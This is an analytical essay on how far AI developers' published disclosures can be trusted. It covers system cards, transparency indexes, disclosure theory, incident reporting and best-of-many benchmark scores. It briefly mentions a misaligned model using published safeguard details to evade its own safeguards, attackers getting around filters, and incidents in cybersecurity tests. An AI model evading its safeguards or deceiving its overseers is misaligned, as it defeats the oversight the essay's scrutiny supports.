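# The reliability of what AI developers publish about their own systems, and how it can be verified

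## What AI developers publish about their systems

The companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also write most of what the public can read about those models. They test a model before release, interpret the results, and publish documents describing the results, the risks they see and the safeguards they have added. Any such statement, about a model or about the company's own practices, is a *disclosure*. Governments, customers, journalists and researchers often have only disclosures to rely on, because the training data, the internal tests and the logs of what went wrong stay inside the company. Disclosures are reliable if they are true and the developer hasn't left out anything that would change their meaning, but outsiders can rarely determine either just by reading them.

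### The documents

The model card dates from 2019. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes the original proposal as a structured document with headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". The paper also found that developers who fill in such cards write mainly about what a model can do and how reliably, and much less about fairness or the user's autonomy.

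Large developers now publish far longer documents, usually called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, runs to more than 300 pages. It has chapters on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, harmful requests, the model's tendency to deceive or overstep, its possible welfare, and its scores on dozens of tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review written for the forum LessWrong, describes a card of over 200 pages as typical.

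Developers don't follow a common template. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the documentation of five leading models and found that xAI wrote mostly about refusals and resistance to attack, Meta devoted much space to environmental footprint, and OpenAI had the most extensive safety tests. They counted 947 different section names across those documents and 100 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The inconsistency is partly due to how companies work internally, as engineers, safety staff and communications staff each hold part of the content and work separately. The public mostly learns what outside testers found through developers' own documents, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards frequently mention those testers only in general terms, with little detail on method.

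A *safety framework* is a policy in which a developer states in advance which dangers it will test for and what it will do at each level of danger. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company's system cards assess its models under that policy. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the policy's threshold for novel ones, and added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

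A *risk report* argues at length that the danger from a developer's models is at a stated level, and an *incident report* describes something that went wrong, such as a break-in, a misuse or an unexpected act by the model. Incident reports can change the level of risk a developer states. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It said it was more uncertain after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report.

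Developers also answer questionnaires from outside researchers. The researchers choose the topics, but developers decide how to answer and may decline to. Some of these documents are voluntary, and others are now required by law.

### From a test to a published number

Anthropic reported a score of 88.0 for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic made a decision at each stage, from testing the model to publishing the score.

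The developer chose this test and the others in the system card's capabilities chapter, which is more than fifty pages long. It also chose which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of snapshots, and the card reports results for the final ones unless otherwise noted. The final model also comes in two forms. Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners. Fable 5 is for general use and has filters that redirect sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3 on the test, but in 20.9% of its trials a filter was triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

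For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic also chose the prompts and the *harness*, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. It switched from the Terminus-2 harness to mini-SWE-agent because, at one setting, Terminus-2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often. Anthropic published this reason, which is sensible, but the switch means that the new scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Anthropic ran the model at "high" effort, a setting for how much it reasons before acting. The caption of the card's summary table gives "max" effort as the standard unless otherwise noted, and the Terminal-Bench row has no note. The actual setting appears only in the detailed entry.

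The model made five attempts at each task, 445 in all, and Anthropic averaged them. Counting only the best attempt at each task would have given the same score or a higher one. For another test, BenchCAD, which asks a model to write code for three-dimensional parts, Anthropic dropped 26 of 17,900 items because their reference code did not work. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading dense business documents, the test's maker, Surge AI, averaged only over completed runs and gave Fable 5 a strict pass rate of 29.8%. The summary table uses that figure, although Anthropic wrote that it could not reproduce Surge's numbers and that its own were lower.

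The card also compares Anthropic's models with competitors' in its summary of results. It lists three Terminal-Bench scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 81 from the leaderboard's maintainer, 83 from Anthropic's own run on the same harness, and 83.4 on OpenAI's harness. Anthropic used the highest in the table, which favours GPT-5.5, but the row still compares models that ran on different harnesses. The lead over GPT-5.5 is 4.6 points for the restricted Mythos 5 but only 0.9 for Fable 5, which the public can use. The executive summary reduces these results to "state-of-the-art scores on a very wide range of benchmarks".

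The choice of set-up can matter more than that. On OfficeQA Pro, which tests work with numbers in old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 0.9 points when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 9.8 points when Databricks, which made the test, supplied them as images. The card includes both results, and the table shows the second.

Companies also leave out whatever they regard as secret or dangerous. Anthropic, for example, describes its training data as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-generated material but does not list the sources. Such omissions are not marked the way redactions are, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

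Developers also decide whether and when to publish. Anthropic's card is dated 9 June 2026. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was so late with its Gemini 2.5 model card that British lawmakers took up the matter, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

Anthropic has corrected its system cards after publication. Two days after publishing one system card, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also used that card to correct an older score. It had under-reported how well an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, operated a computer, because of a faulty zoom tool and a tight limit on output, so the error was not in the company's favor. One day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. It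 also revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the group's latest report. Both cards open with a dated list of changes, but these lists don't include any errors that Anthropic has not noticed or has chosen not to list.

### Four qualities of a disclosure

*Accuracy* is whether a statement is true. Anthropic first wrote that Fable 5 did best on a test called Vending-Bench at "max effort", then corrected this to "high effort". By the company's own account, only the second statement is accurate, though both look equally convincing.

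A disclosure is *complete* if it includes the facts that would change a reader's conclusion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes two figures from Meta for the greenhouse gases from training Llama 4: 1,999 tons based on where it used the electricity, and zero after counting the clean energy it had matched to that use. A reader who has both figures can decide which one matters. Some companies give only the environmental impact of one average exchange with a model. That figure leaves out training, and because most companies do not publish their total usage, readers usually cannot use it to calculate the total impact of those exchanges.

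*Precision* is how narrowly a statement specifies the facts. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs listed the hardware for one of its models as "768 NVIDIA A100s and 2048 TPUv4s". For a later model it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between two makers. The second statement is less precise but may well be just as true.

A statement is *checkable* if someone other than the developer could find out whether it is true. Anthropic writes that its web crawler follows the instructions site owners post for crawlers, and any owner who keeps server logs can test that. It also writes that it conducts "due diligence" on its training data, but that phrase doesn't specify any action an outsider could check for.

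### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, tries to measure each year how much developers disclose. A foundation model is a large general model on which people build many products. The team asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and tests; and 36 concern its use and effects. A company gets one point for each question on which it discloses enough. Two researchers score every answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. The company then sees its scores and may contest them or add information. In 2025, this stage raised the average score by 9.71 points.

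| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The research team, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

Changes of method explain a good part of both the rise and the fall in the average score. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) stopped searching the web and asked companies to submit reports. In these reports, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which raised the 2024 average from about 44 to 58. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new questions, made several old ones stricter and left only nine unchanged. It also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The drop from 58 to 40.69 is therefore not a like-for-like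 measure of growing secrecy. Some companies did disclose less, though. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs likewise stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

Stanford HAI describes the whole industry as opaque on four subjects: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effect on society. The average company satisfied 15% of the questions about the properties of its training data and 25% of those about usage. Ten of the thirteen companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. IBM is the main exception, and its score of 95 points makes it hard to argue that disclosure on these subjects is impossible. But even IBM scored nothing on a few questions. No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its model or disclosed how far its test questions overlap with its training data. The lack of overlap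 figures matters for scores like the 88.0 above, because a model trained on the test questions may be reproducing memorized answers.

Twelve of the thirteen companies reported capability tests, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, supplied the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before release and reported the results on release.

The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. IBM earned the point for the cost of building its model by stating a figure of $10 million, and Writer, a smaller developer, earned it by stating $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders would find this cost very difficult to estimate, so the point rests on the company's word. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asks for explicit statements so that anyone could re-score a company in the same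 way. This makes the scoring repeatable but does not verify the underlying fact. Yes-or-no scoring also captures little about precision. For example, AI21 Labs' vaguer account of its hardware did not change its score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) also warned that a company might collect points by declaring that it does not share certain information and giving a justification.

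Much of the material also comes from the companies being scored. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as the six that the team researched itself. The seven could release facts that no search would have found, and they may already have been more open. On six questions that depend on something already public, such as a list of changes to the model, they led by only 4.6 points to 3.5. A high score therefore partly reflects the work a company put into answering.

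Mamirov and colleagues object to this reliance on self-reporting. They use only information anyone can find online, and three language models vote on how fully it covers each item. They score xAI at about 80% of full documentation, while the 2025 index gave it 14 points out of 100. The two projects looked at different sets of models and weight safety differently, but the gap is wide enough to show how much a company's score depends on which questions the evaluators choose.

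## Why developers publish a selected picture

A developer that chooses its own tests, settings and wording has a motive to choose the ones that make its product look good. This works on readers even though any of them could guess that a missing result is probably a bad one. If every reader did so, a company would gain nothing by leaving results out. Economists developed this idea into a theory in the early 1980s. The theory is useful here mainly because it identifies the conditions under which selection should disappear, and AI developers and their readers meet few of them.

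### Why silence should give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples but can't see inside. The seller may say as little as it likes but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so it doesn't depend on competition or reputation.

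The same reasoning applies to a group of companies. Suppose each AI company has a score on one safety test, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers judge a silent company by their best estimate of its score. If all the companies are silent, that estimate is 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent then average 25, so those above 25 gain by publishing too. The estimate halves each time, and the seventh estimate is below 1. In general, if all companies below some score *T* stay silent, readers estimate their scores at *T*/2, so a company just under *T* would do better to publish. This incentive disappears only when *T* = 0. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

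Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman and a buyer, and noted that it assumes the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back. This amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card can't do that, because developers don't mark what they have left out.

The argument also applies only to claims that someone can verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any jeweller can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can test because "best" has no definite meaning. AI test scores fall somewhere in between. They look as measurable as a diamond's weight, but few developers supply what an outsider would need to repeat the measurement.

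### When silence pays

Unravelling stops early if publishing has a cost of its own, apart from the impression that the result makes. Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simple version for students at Stanford. A company with score *T* gets *T* − *c* if it publishes, where *c* is the cost, and readers' estimate of the silent companies if it doesn't. In the example that estimate is *T*/2. The company at the threshold is indifferent between the two:

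*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, every company scoring below 20 stays silent. If it costs 50 points or more, nobody publishes. Silence is also weaker evidence of a low score than when publishing is free. With a 10-point cost, silent companies score 10 on average instead of 0. Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) cites a later result of Verrecchia's that the score below which companies stay silent falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise result does the company more damage. A developer should therefore find it easier to keep quiet about a loose, exploratory test than about a standard one.

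In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Ronald Dye (1985) asks why managers also withhold information that is harmless to release, such as earnings forecasts, which would move a company's share price without changing its future earnings. In Dye's model, readers don't know whether the company has a result, and a company without one can't prove that.

To see how much protection this gives, take 200 companies, of which 100 have no result. Readers have no reason to think these better or worse than average, so they count as 50. The other 100 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If those below *T* stay silent, there are *T* of them and they average *T*/2. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so their estimate for any silent company is the average over both:

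(100 × 50 + *T* × *T*/2) / (100 + *T*).

A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing *T* or by passing for this average. Setting the two equal gives

5,000 + *T*²/2 = 100*T* + *T*², or *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0,

and the positive solution is *T* = 100(√2 − 1), about 41.4. Companies that score below 41 hide among those with nothing to report, and readers take a company that scored 5 for one that scored 41. The protection shrinks slowly as untested companies become rarer. If only one company in ten has no result, those below 24 still stay silent.

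AI developers choose their own tests, so a missing score may mean that the result was poor or that nobody ran the test. A developer could remove this ambiguity without publishing any scores by stating which tests it had run. Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* describes one way investors can discover that management withheld information. Investors learn bad news from another source, and management then releases information showing that things are less bad than investors feared. Management evidently had that information earlier and chose not to release it.

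A company with many results can publish only the best ones. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and a careful buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst of those reported. But the buyer can't tell how much to discount the reported facts without knowing how many there were to choose from. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and publishes the best five. Those five will average about 86, although all 20 average about 50. With only 10 tests, the best five would average about 73.

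All of this assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in an experiment where senders could reveal private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Their stated expectations were right on average, so withholding was a sound response. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Readers of AI disclosures rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what an unpublished result was.

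Silence can benefit a company with a low score even if most readers are sceptical. In the earlier example of companies with scores from 0 to 100, suppose that every company now has a result and can publish it for free. A third of readers assume that a silent company has an average score of 50, the rest reason correctly, and each company cares about readers' average opinion. Companies that score below 25 then stay silent, because the sceptical readers put them at 12.5 and the trusting third at 50, which gives an average of 25 across all readers.

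### What an AI developer stands to lose

A developer has reason to hide bad results because they can reduce sales and investment. A customer choosing between two models may go by a few points on a coding test, and an investor who sees a weak score may expect lower revenue. But hiding a weak score only helps the developer if readers are trusting or can't tell whether the score exists. Publishing results can also help rivals or attackers and expose the developer to lawsuits. These are costs in Verrecchia's sense, and they can make a developer withhold good results as well as bad ones.

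Smith points out that rivalry can favour disclosure or secrecy, depending on whether good news for one company is also good news for its competitors. A company is better off announcing a lead that others can't share, since this may discourage them, and keeping quiet about evidence that a method works or that demand for a product is strong, since this helps competitors too. By that logic, an AI developer would announce a record score and conceal how it trained the model, which is roughly the pattern in the transparency index. A training method that a rival could copy is what Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls "proprietary" information, meaning that releasing it lowers the value of the company's own future cash flows.

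*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes what competitors could learn from disclosures about models that developers use inside their own companies, for example to write code, generate training data or do AI research. Stating how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy. Naming an internal model's family could alert rivals to a new training run well before release. A list of the models' tasks could show competitors uses they hadn't thought of.

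The prospect of regulation can also discourage disclosure. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may attract scrutiny if it admits that its models work with great autonomy or little human oversight. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which better news about a company makes an outside party more likely to take action that harms it. In some outcomes of that model, the company publishes only middling results. A developer that tests its model's hacking ability could have a similar incentive, because a low score suggests a weak product and a very high one invites restrictions.

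The fear of liability is harder to document for AI developers. A written statement that a company knew about a flaw can become evidence against it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier interviews in which people who write AI documentation worried about legal exposure, competitors and reputation. The threat of a lawsuit can also encourage disclosure if investors or customers can sue over bad news that came too late, so its effect depends on what the law punishes.

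Companies sometimes publish bad news. According to Smith, managers issue unfavourable forecasts more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for being forthcoming. Anthropic raised its own published risk rating, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look good in the short term, although a company that markets itself on safety may also benefit from such candour.

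### The developers' case for withholding

A public document gives every reader the same information. Customers learn a little about a product from a description of how its filter detects requests for help with weapons, but attackers may learn how to get around the filter. The developer can't take the description back, and the people harmed may have no connection with the company. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use the same details to evade its own safeguards. They also warn that if a company announced a large shift of computing power towards internal research, competitors might feel forced to speed up. Someone who worries about haste in AI development therefore has reason to prefer that the company not announce the shift.

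Publishing honestly can also put a company at a disadvantage. In the example where half the companies have no result, a company that publishes a score of 30 looks worse than a silent one that scored 5, because readers assume the silent one scored 41. A developer that tests more thoroughly than its rivals will tend to find more faults, and if it is the only one to publish them, the public may conclude that its models are the most dangerous. Thorough testing is also expensive. Charnock and colleagues say that some of the tests that best track progress in automated AI research are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power.

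These are serious arguments, but most of them are arguments against publishing particular details to everyone at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead publish a summary, wait a short time before publishing, or give the details to a regulator or to a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement. They point out that Anthropic revealed an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, which gives some indication of the pace of its research without exposing how the work is organised. These options have drawbacks, since a summary is harder to check than the data behind it and the public has to trust whoever reads a confidential report. Charnock and colleagues also concede that no such arrangement fully removes the risk to a developer's reputation.

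That concession helps separate good reasons from pretexts. Harm to a developer's reputation comes from readers learning something they would want to know, so fear of that harm can't justify withholding it. A developer has a good reason when it can explain how someone else would use a specific fact to do damage. Attackers could use the exact rules of a filter, but it is hard to see what they would gain from knowing how many prompts the developer tested it on. If a developer cites security as its reason for withholding both, the explanation is convincing only for the rules.

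A genuine reason for withholding a result should also apply whether the result is good or bad. A developer that publishes a figure when it is flattering and calls the same kind of figure confidential a year later gives readers grounds for suspicion. If IBM has published a kind of fact that a rival keeps secret, the rival has to explain how its position differs. There may be a real difference, because a company with a technical lead has more to lose from disclosure.

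Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)* that the cost of releasing proprietary information may fall over time, and the threshold for disclosure with it. Commercial secrecy is therefore a weaker excuse for withholding information about a model that the company has already replaced twice. A developer with a sound reason for secrecy can usually say when that reason will lapse, or name someone outside the company who has seen the material. If it won't publish a summary, set a later release date or allow a confidential review, it is more likely to be avoiding judgement than preventing a leak. But a result can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and then even the developer's staff may be unsure which reason led to the decision.

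### What vendors told US public agencies

Kuehnert and colleagues studied what AI vendors disclosed to potential government buyers. The GovAI Coalition, an association of more than 600 US state and local public bodies, offers its members an *AI FactSheet* with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about how a system works, what data they trained it on, how well it performs and who is responsible for it. Vendors must complete a FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to its member agencies, but they decide how much to say in their answers. The coalition keeps a public register of completed FactSheets and reviews them mainly for completeness, leaving each agency to judge the technical quality and accuracy of the answers.

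The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers separately scored how much relevant information each answer contained, using a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements. The researchers did not test the products, so the study can't show whether the vendors with the least informative answers had the weakest systems.

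Vendors did best at describing what their product was for and where it should not be used, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 earned the lowest score. One wrote that it had gathered its data by "proprietary methods", and another that it had used tens of thousands of images, without saying what they showed. Ten more named the type of data, such as old project files from city permit offices, but rarely said which cities had supplied them.

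More than half of the vendors, 21 of 39, gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others reported a figure that nobody could interpret, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset. Some answered the question about performance with a sales argument, such as a claim that their product cut the time to write a report by 70 to 90%. That is useful to a buyer, but an agency can't tell from it how often the reports are wrong or whom the errors affect.

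In the interviews, several vendors described the FactSheet as a chance to stand out from competitors and reach new customers. They also gave reasons for leaving things out. One vendor assumed that anything it wrote could end up with a rival, because US public-records laws let competitors request documents that a company has sent to a government agency. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many had built their products on a model from a larger developer such as OpenAI and said they did not know what data had gone into it.

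This last reason means that Dye's condition holds in practice. Some vendors have no answer, and an agency can't easily tell them from vendors who have one but would rather not give it. Some readers were also less demanding than Grossman's buyers. One public official said that what mattered was whether a product solved the problem, and both sides acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers.

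The vendors in the interviews came from firms of at most 200 people, so the findings don't apply directly to companies like Google or Anthropic, which have large testing teams and know what went into their own models. A large developer has less excuse for an empty answer, but it may have more to hide from competitors, and most of its readers have less leverage than a government agency about to sign a contract.

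Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to use the FactSheet to open a conversation, and not to rely on it as the basis for a technical evaluation. One agency official recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The researchers take this as a sign that a working relationship can lead to better disclosure. The example is encouraging, but the public learns nothing from a private conversation between a vendor and its customer.

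### Transparency as performance

Researchers who study organisations have questioned whether publishing simply lets outsiders see a company without changing it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarises a distinction that Oana Albu and Mikkel Flyverbom drew in 2019. On the *verification* view, transparency lets people see what an organisation is really like, judge it and act. The *performative* view, which doesn't imply that the transparency is fake, holds that the work of becoming transparent changes the organisation, because people in it do things differently when they have to produce an account of what they do.

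The coalition influenced what vendors wrote in the FactSheets by making their answers easier to obtain. It put completed forms in a searchable public register so that agencies could find them. This also gave vendors an audience of future customers, and many wrote for that audience. Vendors also became more guarded because they knew a competitor could request their answers.

Publishing can improve a developer's safety practices. Charnock and colleagues expect a developer to follow its safety practices more closely if it describes them in public, and they cite evidence from other workplaces that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A company that has to state each year how many people review changes to its training software must first count them, and may decide there are too few. This benefit doesn't depend on outsiders reading the document closely.

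Staff may learn to produce good documents instead of following good practice. If a questionnaire asks only whether a company tests for a certain danger, the easiest way to answer yes is to run a small test that is unlikely to find anything. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe David Heald's 2012 distinction between *nominal* transparency, where information is available, and *effective* transparency, where someone can understand and use it. An organisation can publish a great deal and still be only nominally transparent. It can even hide an awkward fact by releasing so much material that nobody finds it, and a 300-page system card may have that effect even if nobody intends it.

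## How published information goes wrong

A document can mislead readers without containing a false sentence. The developer may have left something out, published only its best result or tested the model badly, or it may not know what happened. These cases can look identical to a reader, but the developer is much more to blame in some than in others, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

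### Silence and delay

Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 late. These failures were unusually easy to notice, because anyone could see that the documents were missing. Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, according to Stanford HAI. Meta's score in the transparency index fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, partly because the questions were stricter.

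A late document does most of its harm soon after a model's release, when customers and journalists are forming their opinion of the model. By the time the document appears, they may have moved on. As in Dye's disclosure model, readers can't tell whether a developer is withholding a missing report to hide bad results or whether its staff never finished it.

Silence about incidents is easier to measure, because outsiders sometimes record the same events independently. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI systems that draws on news reports. Of 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026, they could match 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet and Meta together accounted for more than half of these incidents. For each incident, the researchers then searched the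 company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, over the following 12 months. These filings include annual and quarterly reports and short notices of important events.

| What the company's filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence of the incident | 3 |
| General warnings about the same technology and the same harm | 84 |
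| General warnings that matched less closely | 194 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies disclosed something specific about 7 of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. They disclosed three within six months and all seven within a year. Extending the search to two years added none, although two years had not yet passed for the most recent incidents. The disclosures mostly concerned incidents that had cost the company money or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its self-driving unit, Cruise. The researchers found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose the more harmful incidents, but seven cases are too few to settle that.

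These figures don't show that anyone broke the law. US securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident that seriously hurts one person may not significantly affect Alphabet's accounts. The sample includes only events that journalists had already covered, so it can't show how companies treat failures that nobody outside has noticed. The researchers had to exclude another 243 incidents because they involved private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in December 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

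*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used an easier test, asking whether a company had ever warned investors about the type of harm that occurred, from a list of 24 types. The study gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and found 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed reports both before and after. For half of these, the company didn't mention the type of harm before the incident or in its next report. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of cases, close to Chincholikar and Chawla's result. The two studies share a database, so they aren't fully independent.

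Companies had warned of the relevant type of harm in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of damage to the flow of information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings contained no matching warning for this loss, which mattered a great deal to the outlets but hardly at all to Alphabet's shareholders.

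The share of incidents without a matching warning depends partly on how finely one sorts the harms. It is 50% with 24 categories, 42% with seven broad ones, and 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. AI models did most of the sorting, and their labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 incidents.

Companies seldom added a warning after an incident. Of the 1,049 incidents involving a type of harm the company had not previously mentioned, only 99 were followed by a mention of it in the company's next report. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a count showing that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Investors can learn very little from these filings about the harm AI has already caused, even though they are reading far more about its possible risks.

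### Choosing the best of many runs

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers convert the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents, and publish a ranking that companies and journalists follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. In the first three months of 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The study found none from academic laboratories.

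Publishing the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it will be somewhat too high or too low. Suppose that every version has the same true level *μ*, and that the errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve with standard error *σ*. The score of version *k* is then *μ* + *σZ*ₖ, where *Z*ₖ is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single version has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high. Among 27 versions, the chance that at least one does so is

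1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 46%.

To find how far the best score will exceed the true level on average, let Φ(*x*) be the probability that one version's *Z* is below *x*, and *φ*(*x*) the height of the bell curve at *x*. All 27 are below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)²⁷, so the average of the largest is

∫ *x* · 27 *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)²⁶ d*x* ≈ 2.0.

A company that publishes the best score from 27 equally good versions can expect it to be about two standard errors above the true score. Most of this overestimate comes from the first few versions. The expected overestimate is 0.56 standard errors with two versions, 1.54 with ten, and 2.25 with 50.

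Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and roughly a quarter of identical pairs would differ by 17 points or more, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

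A company would normally test versions that differ. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Some of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality. If the true quality of the versions varied as much as the measurement error, the highest-scoring of 27 versions would score about 28 points above the average version, and on average half of that lead would come from better quality and the rest from luck. The researchers' own simulation suggests larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

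Picking the strongest candidate is ordinary engineering, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to pick it, because that score is partly luck. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove the luck. Readers who knew there had been 27 candidates could also roughly correct the score themselves, but the site did not require companies to reveal the private versions. It also did not guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

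Private testing also gives a company more data, because each version collects prompts from the site's users. When Singh and colleagues went from one version to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. This increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena's ranking, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A company can therefore raise its position by learning what the site's voters ask and like.

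The study can't show how much Llama 4 gained, because the researchers never saw the scores of Meta's private versions. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this conflict of interest. The published score is misleading whether or not anyone meant it to be. Meta tested its 27 versions deliberately, but the site allowed this, and Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the site's problems may have grown out of a series of concessions to large companies.

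### Weak elicitation in danger tests

Developers want high scores on coding tests, but low scores suit them better on tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, because a high score may oblige them to add expensive safeguards or delay the release. The score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. A model may fail because it lacked a tool or gave its answer in the wrong format. Users who want the dangerous result can fix such problems, so this kind of failure is weak evidence of what the model could do for them.

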